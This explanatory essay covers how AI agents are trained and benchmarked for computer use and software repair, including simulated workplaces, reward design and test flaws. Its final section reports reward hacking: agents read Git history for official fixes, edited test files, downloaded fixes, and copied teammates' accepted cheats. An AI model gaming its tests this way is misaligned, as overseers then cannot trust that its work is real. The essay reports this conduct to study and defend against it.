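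These projects already had rewards, restarts and copied websites, yet they made little progress. The World of Bits agents learned various simple tasks with help from human demonstrations, and OpenAI dropped Universe within two years. Karpathy, who worked on both, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the attempt came far too early. An agent that presses keys and clicks at random hardly ever reaches a reward, so it uses a lot of computation and learns almost nothing.

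Six years after World of Bits, *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) used an ordinary pretrained language model on the same kind of browser task. The model read the page's code, wrote a plan, then criticised and revised it. It succeeded in about 90% of attempts with a handful of demonstrations per task and no further training.

### What the agents of 2017 lacked

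*The Second Half* (2025), an essay by Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributes the difference to what an agent knows before it starts to practise. Reinforcement learning needs an algorithm, an environment and prior knowledge. Researchers concentrated on the algorithm for decades, and OpenAI then invested heavily in environments. This produced agents that played Dota well but none that could navigate a website, and skills from one game did not carry over to another. In Yao's account, pretraining on language supplied the missing prior knowledge.

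In *The Second Half*, Yao describes pretraining, scale and reasoning as parts of one recipe. For a classical learning agent, thinking would be a strange kind of action, because it changes nothing in the environment and there are endlessly many thoughts to choose from. Pretraining steers a model toward useful thoughts, so it can reason its way through a screen it has never encountered. Yao thinks this recipe now works for software engineering, mathematics, creative writing and mouse-and-keyboard control.

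A model that can read "Submit" and knows what submitting means starts with far better odds of completing a task than one that clicks at random. The task area in World of Bits was 160 pixels square, so a random click hits a button of 40 by 20 pixels about once in 32 tries. If a task needs five such clicks in the right order and a wrong click ends the episode, random clicking succeeds about once in 34 million episodes.

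Networks also became thousands of times larger between 2017 and 2023, and developers trained them with far more computation, so Yao's before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested that effect more directly in *From Pixels to UI Actions*. They trained the same network, with fewer than 300 million parameters, on the same human demonstrations of browser tasks, once with pretraining and once without. Pretraining, which consisted of turning screenshots of web pages into simplified page code, raised the score from 17.1 to 66.5 out of 100. Network size can't explain this difference, although the pretrained network was also trained with more computation.

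DeepMind had shown a year earlier that a network could learn these tasks without language pretraining. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers*, paid 77 people to record 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 browser tasks. The network learned to imitate the demonstrations, practised the tasks by reinforcement learning, and matched average human performance. But the recordings took about 6,300 hours, or about 60 per task, though a typical task lasts less than ten seconds. In the same year, Gur and colleagues at Google found that a pretrained language model completed 50% more of these tasks than the previous best imitation-trained network, using 192 times less data.

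Prior knowledge seems to reduce the demonstrations and practice an agent needs, much as unpaired text reduced the number of sentence pairs a translation model needs. But agents still need practice. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) taught a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to operate Android phones. It completed 17.7% of tasks after imitating human recordings and 67.2% after reinforcement learning on emulated phones. An agent built on GPT-4V, a much larger model without this practice, completed 8.3%. Environments like those OpenAI built in 2016 became useful once agents could succeed in them some of the time.

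### Pixels, page code and programmed calls

An agent can operate the same software in several ways. For example, it can approve an invoice by working from pixels, which means it receives a screenshot and clicks at a certain point. It can also work from page code, in which case it receives a text list of the buttons and fields and chooses to press number 37, labelled "Approve". Or it can use a programmed call, which skips the screen and sends the software a command such as "approve invoice 1182". Many developers now describe such commands to models in a standard format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

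Each of the three interfaces has a different problem. The screen, mouse and keyboard work the same way for almost every program, but what appears on the screen changes with each redesign. A web page's code also changes, and it may leave out anything the page draws as an image. API calls are precise and fast, but each program has its own set, and many older programs have none.

Several experiments have compared interfaces on the same tasks. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop, in programs such as a spreadsheet and a browser. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used WebArena, a collection of copied websites. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extended the OSWorld tasks with programmed calls.

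| Tasks and model | Without programmed calls | With programmed calls |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, GPT-4 models | 5.3% from screenshots, 12.2% from a text list of screen elements | not tested |
| WebArena, GPT-4o | 14.8% | 29.2% with calls alone, 38.9% with calls and browsing |
| OSWorld-MCP, OpenAI o3, 15 steps | 8.3% | 20.4% |
| OSWorld-MCP, Claude Sonnet 4, 50 steps | 40.1% | 43.3% |

Calls helped every model, but they added only three points for the model that was already good at using a screen. Different step limits may explain part of this gap, since a call saves several clicks, which helps an agent limited to 15 steps more than one limited to 50.

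Agents that use only the screen have since become very strong on short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings, has a category called "Foundation E2E GUI" for models that work without page code or the ability to run code. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in that category in August 2026, while the leader on the full board, which also allows those aids, scored 90.2%. A single model that turns pixels into clicks is about as close to end-to-end learning as computer use gets. OpenAI also promotes this approach for GPT-6 Astra, which is meant to navigate software as a person does so that developers need not build a separate link to every application (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

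Even small changes to the interface can raise an agent's score by several points. Steel.dev records that Claude Mythos Preview's score on the corrected version of OSWorld rose from 79.6% to 85.4% after Anthropic revised its harness. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the harder *OSWorld 2.0*, switching from standard to batched tool calls raised the share of tasks completed from 18.5% to 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 13.9% to 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark has 108 tasks, so those gains amount to roughly two and five tasks, and chance may account for some of the improvement.

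Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) objects that agents do well largely by avoiding the interface. Older benchmarks suited them because most had static pages, clean text versions of the screen and a small set of actions. Agents also use enormous amounts of reasoning to work around clicks. For example, an agent might edit a spreadsheet file with a script instead of opening the spreadsheet program. The person who wanted the spreadsheet may not care, but the agent gets no practice for a tax portal that can only be used by clicking its buttons. Fable 5's screen-only score weakens the objection for short tasks.

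### Building the workplace

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes in detail how to build a simulated workplace for testing agents. Training environments need the same parts. In one task, an agent has to submit an expense claim by following instructions in a PDF, using an old-fashioned reimbursement portal, reading the amount off a messy receipt, and tracing the order through an email inbox and a bank account.

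Builders of simulated workplaces first copy the applications. XLANG Lab hosts its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, alongside ordinary desktop programs. Live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and can't be reset to an earlier state, while a copy always starts in the same state.

They then fill the copies with data. The expense claim would be impossible with an empty inbox and would make no sense with inconsistent data, so names, dates, amounts and earlier messages have to agree across every program. XLANG Lab adapts real documents where possible and writes synthetic records only for privacy, release or control over the task.

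Realistic tasks are hard to find. Companies rarely publish complete workflows because these involve private data and in-house tools. About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and drew on online discussions and their own work. Tasks proposed by a language model had unrealistic documents, combined unrelated operations and were open to reward hacking.

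Parts of the environment also react to the agent. During the expense claim, a new email arrives that changes what the agent should do, and two records disagree in a way that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to notice that it should ask. A language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts about the task.

When the agent stops, a program inspects the final state. It checks an average of 27 points per task, in no fixed order, because an agent may have several good ways to reach the same result. Most are simple checks of files and records. A language model judges questions such as whether an email suits the situation, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. Afterwards the system restores the starting state for the next attempt.

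The builders also have to check the programs that grade the tasks. For example, a task might ask for the shortest walking route between several places, but if the grading program checks only the places on the route, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. XLANG Lab had a coding agent write tests, two people complete every task, and several strong models attempt each one. It then revised or removed tasks that could reward a wrong answer or reject a right one.

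Other test builders have been less careful. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In about two-thirds of those cases, the checking program had rejected a valid solution, and in the rest, the task was broken. When benchmarks are used to compare agents, errors this frequent mainly make rankings less reliable. If developers use the same check as an outcome reward, training will discourage the agent from solutions that work. The audit covered only attempts marked as failures, so it can't show how often bad work passes.

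Partial credit also gives agent tasks something like the dense metric they are supposed to lack. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides just over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals. Language models judge whether the agent reached each one, and Dong compared their verdicts with human annotations. Developers could reward agents for reaching these subgoals during training, but each reward would give the agent something new to exploit.

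#### A calendar example

OpenEnv is an open-source project meant to give all these environments the same controls. A training program starts an episode with "reset", sends an action with "step" and checks the current situation with "state". These commands are the same for a word game and an office program, so developers don't have to rebuild the connection to the training system for each new environment.

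*Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes a calendar environment built by the company Turing. The agent schedules meetings but can see only part of other people's calendars, and must work out what it may change and in which order. It succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named calendars by their exact identifiers, but about 40% of the time when the task described the same calendars in ordinary words.

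The software and the calls were the same in both versions. The agent lacked a reliable way to get from a phrase such as "the design team's calendar" to the right entry. In image recognition, the organisers had removed this kind of difficulty in advance by fixing the list of possible answers. A developer can remove it here by putting identifiers in every task, but the agent would then practise on unrealistic requests, because office workers do not refer to calendars by serial number.

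The foundation's article also reports faulty rewards. In an environment where models draw a pelican on a bicycle, checks on the drawing's shape rewarded bicycle-like geometry even though the model had not learned to draw the bird. In a watercolour project, a painting scored zero whenever its display program timed out. Suppose four equally good paintings would each score 0.8, but one times out and gets zero. The group average is then 0.6, and training pushes the model away from the painting that timed out and towards the other three. The developer fixed this by leaving such attempts out of the group.

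### What the environments cost

Chinese laboratories have published the clearest figures. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that it had generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 task prompts for its V3.2 model, and that it had used over 10% as much computation for later training as for pretraining. Moonshot AI reported in July 2025 that it had collected over 3,000 real software tools and generated more than 20,000 synthetic ones for Kimi K2. American laboratories publish much less. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

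Much of this money goes to specialist suppliers. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI, after interviewing people in the business, estimated that a task usually costs roughly $200 to $2,000, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis put the price of one copied website at about $20,000. At Epoch AI's prices, 85,000 hand-made tasks would cost $17 million to $170 million, which helps explain why DeepSeek had models generate many of its own.

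The price comes from labour. In OSWorld 2.0, a skilled person takes a median of 1.6 hours to do one task, and two people did each task to check it. If the average time is close to the median, checking all 108 tasks took about 350 hours, not counting the time spent writing the tasks and building the sites.

Practice also costs money. By Snorkel AI's estimates, one OSWorld 2.0 attempt costs about $26 with GPT-5.5 and $36 with Claude Opus 4.7. Many training methods use groups of eight attempts, and each group would cost between $200 and $290, about the price of one of the cheaper tasks. A laboratory pays less than these customer prices to run its own model, but it has to run the groups repeatedly.

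### Models that play the software and the user

A language model can also simulate the software. Instead of running a real calendar program, the developer prompts a model to generate what the calendar would return for each of the agent's commands. Moonshot AI used such a simulator for Kimi K2's tools, along with models that played the users and a model that judged the results. Creating a new environment this way is much less work because nobody has to write the program. But the model's later responses have to stay consistent with earlier changes, such as a deleted appointment, that a real database would store.

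Moonshot AI therefore also ran coding tasks in real software. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents learn from a simulated environment alone. A model trained on recorded interactions predicted the result of each action, and the agent practised on those predictions. In environments suited to reinforcement learning, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained in the real environment. On WebArena, whose copied sites are awkward to run and reset at scale, they beat every alternative tested by more than 30%.

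MuZero also relied on a learned model, but training on real games corrected that model's mistakes. An agent that practises only on a language model's predictions gets no such correction, and may learn habits that work only because the model wrongly predicts how the software behaves.

Simulated users have been in use for longer. In *τ-bench* (2024), which Yao co-wrote, a model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent talks to the customer and changes bookings or orders while following the company's rules. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, so the grade does not depend on a model's judgment. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks.

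The simulated customer can still distort the result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) ran the shop tasks with different models as the customer, and the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points. The paper also found that agents did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. Real customers change their minds or forget to mention things in ways a cooperative model may not.

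*「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, covers work by Microsoft Research and the University of North Carolina that generates whole "fake computers" to teach agents computer use. According to the headline, these computers produce tasks that even GPT-6 Astra gets wrong. Such tasks could partly fill the role of an opponent, which most office work lacks.

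### Current scores

In 2024 the best model completed 12% of the original OSWorld tasks, while people completed 72%. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a corrected version, released in July 2025. On this version, a table compiled by R&D World (2026) lists scores of 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, and the top score in August 2026 was 90.2%. Since the typical task takes a person about two minutes, these scores mean that agents can now complete most short tasks on a computer.

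OSWorld 2.0 is the better guide to office work. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, a task counts as completed only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for the checkpoints it passed.

| Model, at its highest listed effort | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
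| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

The leading score has more than doubled since the test came out in June 2026, when Opus 4.8 was the best model. The size of the increase is uncertain because Snorkel AI lists a second Opus 5 result at the same effort, with only 31.4% completed, and does not explain the difference.

Completed tasks have a partial score of 100%, so the two columns together give each model's average partial score on the tasks it failed. For Opus 5 this is (77.7 − 44.3) / (100 − 44.3), or about 60%, and for Opus 4.8 it is 43%. Opus 5 finishes more tasks and also gets further into those it doesn't finish. A client may get little value from partly finished tasks, since an expense claim with 60% of the details right would still be sent back.

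*OSWorld 2.0* also found that the agents of June 2026 failed because they forgot conditions stated in the task, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped the final check. They rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. Less than 7% of their effort went into finding and repairing their own mistakes. On the longest workflows, hardly any agent finished a task, even when its partial score was high. As in NetHack, the agents lost track over hundreds of steps, and a more accurate copy of a website would not fix that by itself.

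Newer models are hard to compare on the same scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model a partial score of 72.6% on the part of OSWorld 2.0 that works without the internet, compared with 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75. OpenAI left out Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 because Anthropic had changed the tasks and the grading. The latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are not yet on the leaderboard. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, they passed 46.9% and 47.5%.

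### From the copy to the real site

An early test of transfer to real websites came from *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated shop stocked with over a million real Amazon products. An agent trained there found the right product for about 29% of requests, compared with 59% for skilled people. Without further training, the agent succeeded on roughly a quarter of requests on the real Amazon site and a fifth on eBay. Its success rate was a little lower than in the simulator, but some of what it had learned applied to real shops.

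GUI-GENESIS, whose estimates of practice costs appeared earlier, compares practice in simulated and real apps more directly. It used a model to rebuild real apps as lightweight web pages and write code to check the results. Agents that practised on these copies then attempted new tasks in real apps. They did 14.5% better than the untrained model and 3.3% better than agents that had practised in the real apps. In the real apps, the reward came from judging what was on the screen, which is error-prone. In the copies, a program could look up whether, for example, an order had gone through. The exact reward seems to have more than made up for the copies' lower realism.

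Live websites pose difficulties that designers deliberately leave out of simulated copies. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks across 136 live sites. Most completed about 30%, although some had reported success rates near 90% on an earlier, easier test. OpenAI's Operator completed 61%. Later that year, ByteDance reported 88% on the same tasks for UI-TARS-2, an agent it had trained by reinforcement learning in large numbers of virtual machines. So practice in controlled environments can carry over to the live web, at least for short tasks where a mistake does no lasting harm.

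There is less evidence for longer work, because laboratories seldom publish how much of an agent's skill came from simulated workplaces or how well it performs in real ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

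## How coding agents are trained on software tests

Fixing software is the agent task most like the fields that end-to-end learning took over, mostly because programmers had already built the necessary tools for their own use. Open-source projects keep their code in repositories on sites such as GitHub. A user who finds a bug files an issue describing it in ordinary words. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, usually with tests. Each test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it.

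SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turns these records into tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the problems come from resolved issues in 12 Python projects. An agent gets the text of an issue and the repository from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs two sets of tests the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second already passes and should still pass, which checks that the patch has not broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. These form SWE-bench Verified, which most researchers have since used to test their coding agents.

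### The five conditions in software

GitHub has many resolved issues paired with the code changes that fixed them, but without the steps that led to those changes. For training by trial and error, the tests matter more than the fix, and they come in the same pull request.

Coding agents work through a terminal, which takes typed commands and returns text. Its basic commands have barely changed in decades, but most scaffolds add their own for searching and editing, so a model that moves to another scaffold has to work with a somewhat different interface.

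Coding agents practice in containers, which serve as the simulator. A container is a sealed-off set of files and programs that behaves like a separate computer, and a server can start one in seconds and delete it afterwards. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed 3,699 training attempts, each in a fresh container. An attempt took about 15 minutes on average, including 22 seconds to prepare the container and 36 seconds to run the final tests. That is very slow compared with AlphaZero, which finished over a thousand games of chess per second, but resetting and scoring cause little of the delay.

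Errors are easy to reverse during training. Git, the version control program that most projects use, stores earlier versions of the code, and discarding the container the agent runs in undoes its other changes. Neither would restore a live database that a deployed agent had deleted.

Tests score a patch automatically, but the reward is usually sparse, with no credit for partial progress. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the standard rule: the reward is 1 if the patch passes every test in both sets and 0 otherwise, so an agent that fixes three of four failing tests gets nothing. Early in SWE-Master's training, the model sometimes kept writing and revising its own tests without ever submitting a patch. These attempts got no reward despite their partial progress. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. The developers then made sure every attempt ended in a submission.

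### One training step

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a 30-billion-parameter model on such tasks. Each training step uses 16 issues, and the model makes 64 separate attempts at each, or 1,024 in all. The model works through OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding agents, and has up to 200 turns to find the faulty code, edit it and run whatever checks it chooses. A program then runs the tests on the patch.

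The training program next compares each attempt with the others at the same issue. In the usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), attempt i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where r_i is its reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose 8 of the 64 attempts pass. Then μ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33, so each success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. The 8 successes carry the same total weight as the 56 failures.

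The finished model solved 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Another NVIDIA model that started from the same pretrained network solved 38.8%. The two models' training also differed in mathematics, conversation and much else, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of this practice alone.

### When every attempt fails

A group in which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing, and neither does one in which every attempt succeeds. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both outcomes is

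1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G,

as Zhang, Hu and colleagues show in *AutoScaffold* (2026).

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 8 with both outcomes | Groups of 64 with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 99 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 64 attempts has about a 6% chance of containing a success. If all 16 issues in a step were that hard, the 1,024 attempts would contain one success on average, and more than a third of the steps would contain none. At 15 minutes per attempt, each success would take about 250 hours of agent work. A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but for very hard issues the amount of work rises about as fast as that chance, so each success still takes about as much work.

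### Choosing tasks and giving hints

Developers therefore look for issues that the model can sometimes solve. Yang and colleagues had an intermediate version of their model attempt every issue 16 times, then removed the issues it always solved and nine in ten of those it never solved. Du and colleagues cut 36,884 candidate tasks to 21,681 by removing unsuitable ones and those they could not run or grade reliably. Another model then attempted each remaining task four times, and they kept the 2,699 that it solved one, two or three times.

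This selection made a large difference. When Du and colleagues trained the model on 951 of the selected tasks, its average score on held-out tasks rose to 67.1%. When they trained it on 951 tasks drawn at random from the unselected pool, it showed no net improvement. The screening model had never solved 72.7% of the tasks in that pool and had always solved another 13.4%, so only about one task in seven was likely to produce a mix of successes and failures.

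A good selection of tasks also goes out of date as the model improves. In one of the longer runs, which used groups of eight attempts at the same task, the share of groups in which every attempt had the same outcome rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last. The number of tasks the model failed on all eight attempts fell, but the number it solved on all eight rose by more.

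Hints can help a model learn from issues it could not solve alone. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang et al., 2025) gave a 72-billion-parameter model a second try at issues it had failed, with a hint written by a stronger model. The hint might be a plan, the location of the faulty code or an explanation of the error. Training on 817 environments raised the model's success rate from 9.4% to 22.4%, with no hints at test time. The model reached 19.8% when trained without hints, and 20.8% when trained only to imitate successful attempts. Each figure is uncertain by about 3.5 points, so the experiment is good evidence that the training data helped but weak evidence that the hints did.

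Zhang and colleagues had a teacher model study the learner's attempts and keep rewriting its hints during training. They call the hints scaffolds, but these are temporary text in the prompt, not the control code around an agent. When tested without hints, the learner did 7.2 points better at household tasks in a text game than one trained without hints, and 4.0 points better at questions that required searching. If a hint is so strong that every attempt succeeds, the learner again learns nothing from that group of attempts. A learner trained with a fixed set of published hints did 8.1 points worse at the household tasks than one trained without hints.

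A model can also use its own failed attempt as a hint. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reset the repository after a failure and let a 4-billion-parameter model try again with its failed patch and the test output in the prompt. They reward each attempt separately, so the failed patch gets no credit if the second try succeeds.

| Training | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within two attempts |
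|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 36.3% |
| Ordinary groups | 38.9% | 48.5% |
| Groups with retries after failure | 41.7% | 52.8% |

The untrained model and the one trained on ordinary groups did worse when their second attempt used the test output than when they started afresh. Only the model trained to retry did better with the output. Using an error report therefore seems to be something a model has to learn, at least when it is this small. The two-attempt figures also depend on having the benchmark's own tests after the first attempt, and such tests are rarely available for a new bug.

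### Credit for single steps

Even a group with mixed results provides only rough guidance, because GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined the steps an agent took early in training on household tasks in a text game. About 22% of the steps in failed attempts brought the agent closer to its goal, and about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not. Standard GRPO discourages those helpful steps because the attempt failed, and encourages the unhelpful ones because the attempt succeeded.

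One solution merges all the attempts at a task into a single map, joining them wherever they reach the same situation. Each step gets credit if it shortens the route to the goal. This suits a small game, but two coding attempts rarely leave a repository in exactly the same state.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, instead run the tests after every edit. A second container repeats the agent's edits and tests them while the agent carries on working, which adds only about two seconds to an attempt. The state of the repository then has the score

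Φ = p − 0.1 × [b > 0] − 0.5 × b.

Here p is the share of initially failing tests that now pass, b is the share of initially passing tests that now fail, and the bracket equals 1 if any initially passing test now fails and 0 otherwise. The reward for each edit is proportional to the change in Φ. Suppose an edit fixes 2 of 4 failing tests but breaks 5 of the 100 passing tests. Φ rises from 0 to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.375. If the next edit repairs the five broken tests, Φ rises by another 0.125. An agent therefore gets no net reward for deliberately breaking working code and then repairing it, because the repair only restores the reward it lost.

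The method also gives the agent a small reward for finding the relevant files. Combined with the final reward, this provides something close to the dense metric that coding lacked, although the score can only be as good as the tests.

Containers also allow something like the search in Go programs, because a container can return to a saved state, whereas MuZero could not take back a move in a real game. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes back to as many as four decisions in an attempt, mostly ones where the model was uncertain. At each one, the model takes a different action and continues to the end. The original decision's advantage is the final reward of the original attempt minus that of the alternative, so it is +1 if the original passed and the alternative failed, and 0 if both passed.

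With the same hardware and running time, this method brought a 14-billion-parameter model to 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for ordinary group training. But for the same number of original attempts, the replays raised the total GPU time from 188 to 321 hours. The restored container also has to behave exactly as before, so Li and colleagues ran each task three times and dropped those that gave inconsistent results.

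Better-designed tasks can provide partial credit more directly. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes 1,700 tasks for which experts listed requirements that a program could check one by one. A patch earns credit for each requirement it meets, provided it doesn't break existing functions. A single training pass through these tasks improved the model on six other benchmarks and under three scaffolds. One of those benchmarks has tasks that last several hours, much longer than any in the training set.

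### One model under three scaffolds

Du and colleagues trained the same model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, three separate times on their 2,699 tasks, each time under a different scaffold.

| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands SDK | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 |

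Training changed the model's parameters θ in the formula a = f(π_θ) but not the scaffolds' hand-written logic f, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could do without a scaffold. It does show the model taking over work that a scaffold can do. In the OpenHands run, the share of attempts in which the model reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the number of files it examined before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9. A developer could have written a rule that forces an agent to reread every file it edits, but after this training the rule would be almost redundant. The new habits also lengthened the average attempt from 47 turns to 83.

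The gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8 after training. The model may have come to rely less on its scaffold, or each copy may have adapted to its own, since each was tested with the same scaffold it had trained with. Some of the narrowing could also be chance, because there was only one run per scaffold.

Other results suggest that adaptation is at least part of the explanation. Du and colleagues also tested KAT-Coder, which another company had trained from a newer Qwen model. It beat that Qwen model by 3.4 points under Claude Code but trailed it by 0.4 under OpenHands. *DCAS* (2026) found that scores differed more between scaffolds for models fine-tuned on coding attempts than for the original models. But some skills transfer between scaffolds. In the same study, planning habits a model learned under one scaffold carried over to scaffolds it had never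 used. Yang and colleagues trained their model to repair code without an agent's tools, which raised its score under OpenHands too, though only from 49.8% to 50.8%.

Training a model under several scaffolds at once might prevent it from depending on one. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tried this with four scaffolds and an 8-billion-parameter model. The average gain was only 0.5 to 0.8 points, and there was no clear gain under a fifth scaffold not used in training. The choice of scaffold mattered far more, with average scores ranging from 2.1% to 9.3%. This is a weak test of the idea because the model solved few issues under any scaffold and learned from stored attempts at just 183 tasks instead of making new attempts as it improved.

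Scaffolds also help much stronger models. *DarwinX* (2026) kept Claude Opus 4.8 fixed and let a program improve the scaffold through repeated trials on terminal tasks. With the improved scaffold, the model solved 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for the reference version. All seven skills the program added were about checking the work and making sure it met the task's requirements. Training had strengthened similar habits in the smaller Qwen model.

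Training therefore seems to absorb parts of the scaffold more than it replaces the whole. Decisions such as when to reread a file can move into the model's parameters, but the tools that open the file and run the tests remain outside. Training can also fit a model so closely to one set of tools that it does worse with another.

### What tests miss

Passing the tests doesn't make a patch acceptable to the people who maintain the software. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

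The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches in the study, although the projects had merged all of them. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that the merge rate was 24.2 points below the test score. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback from reviewers, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. Still, a training program that uses only these tests gives a patch the full reward even if a maintainer would send it back, so it doesn't encourage the model to write code that others can easily maintain.

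Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests reject any correct patch that doesn't name a function "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.

Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a score above roughly 84% requires passing some tests that a correct patch could easily fail. A model can pass them if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some problems. On another problem, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

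OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular change, not to define what any acceptable solution must do. This is a disadvantage of using data that people produced for another purpose. ImageNet's makers had to pay for labels, but they could decide exactly what the workers checked.

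These flaws affect comparisons between companies' models more than they affect the training results above. A researcher who tests the same model before and after training uses the same faulty tests both times, and any fixes the model memorised in pretraining should raise both scores.

### Reward hacking

Some attempts pass the tests by cheating. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found that agents read the repository's Git history, which can contain the official fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. Agents also edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% and downloaded the fix from the internet at a rate of 1.9%.

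To prevent cheating, the training system hides the Git history until the attempt is over, limits network access and adds the real tests only when it grades the patch. The graders also need checking, because in about 2.5% of the tasks inspected, the grading program wrongly applied the official fix itself, which could give an agent credit for work it had not done. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they can guard only against the tricks they have found.

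#### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn to cheat from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed the test or report the fault.

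Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing what had been accepted. Of the agents that found an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that found only honest work.

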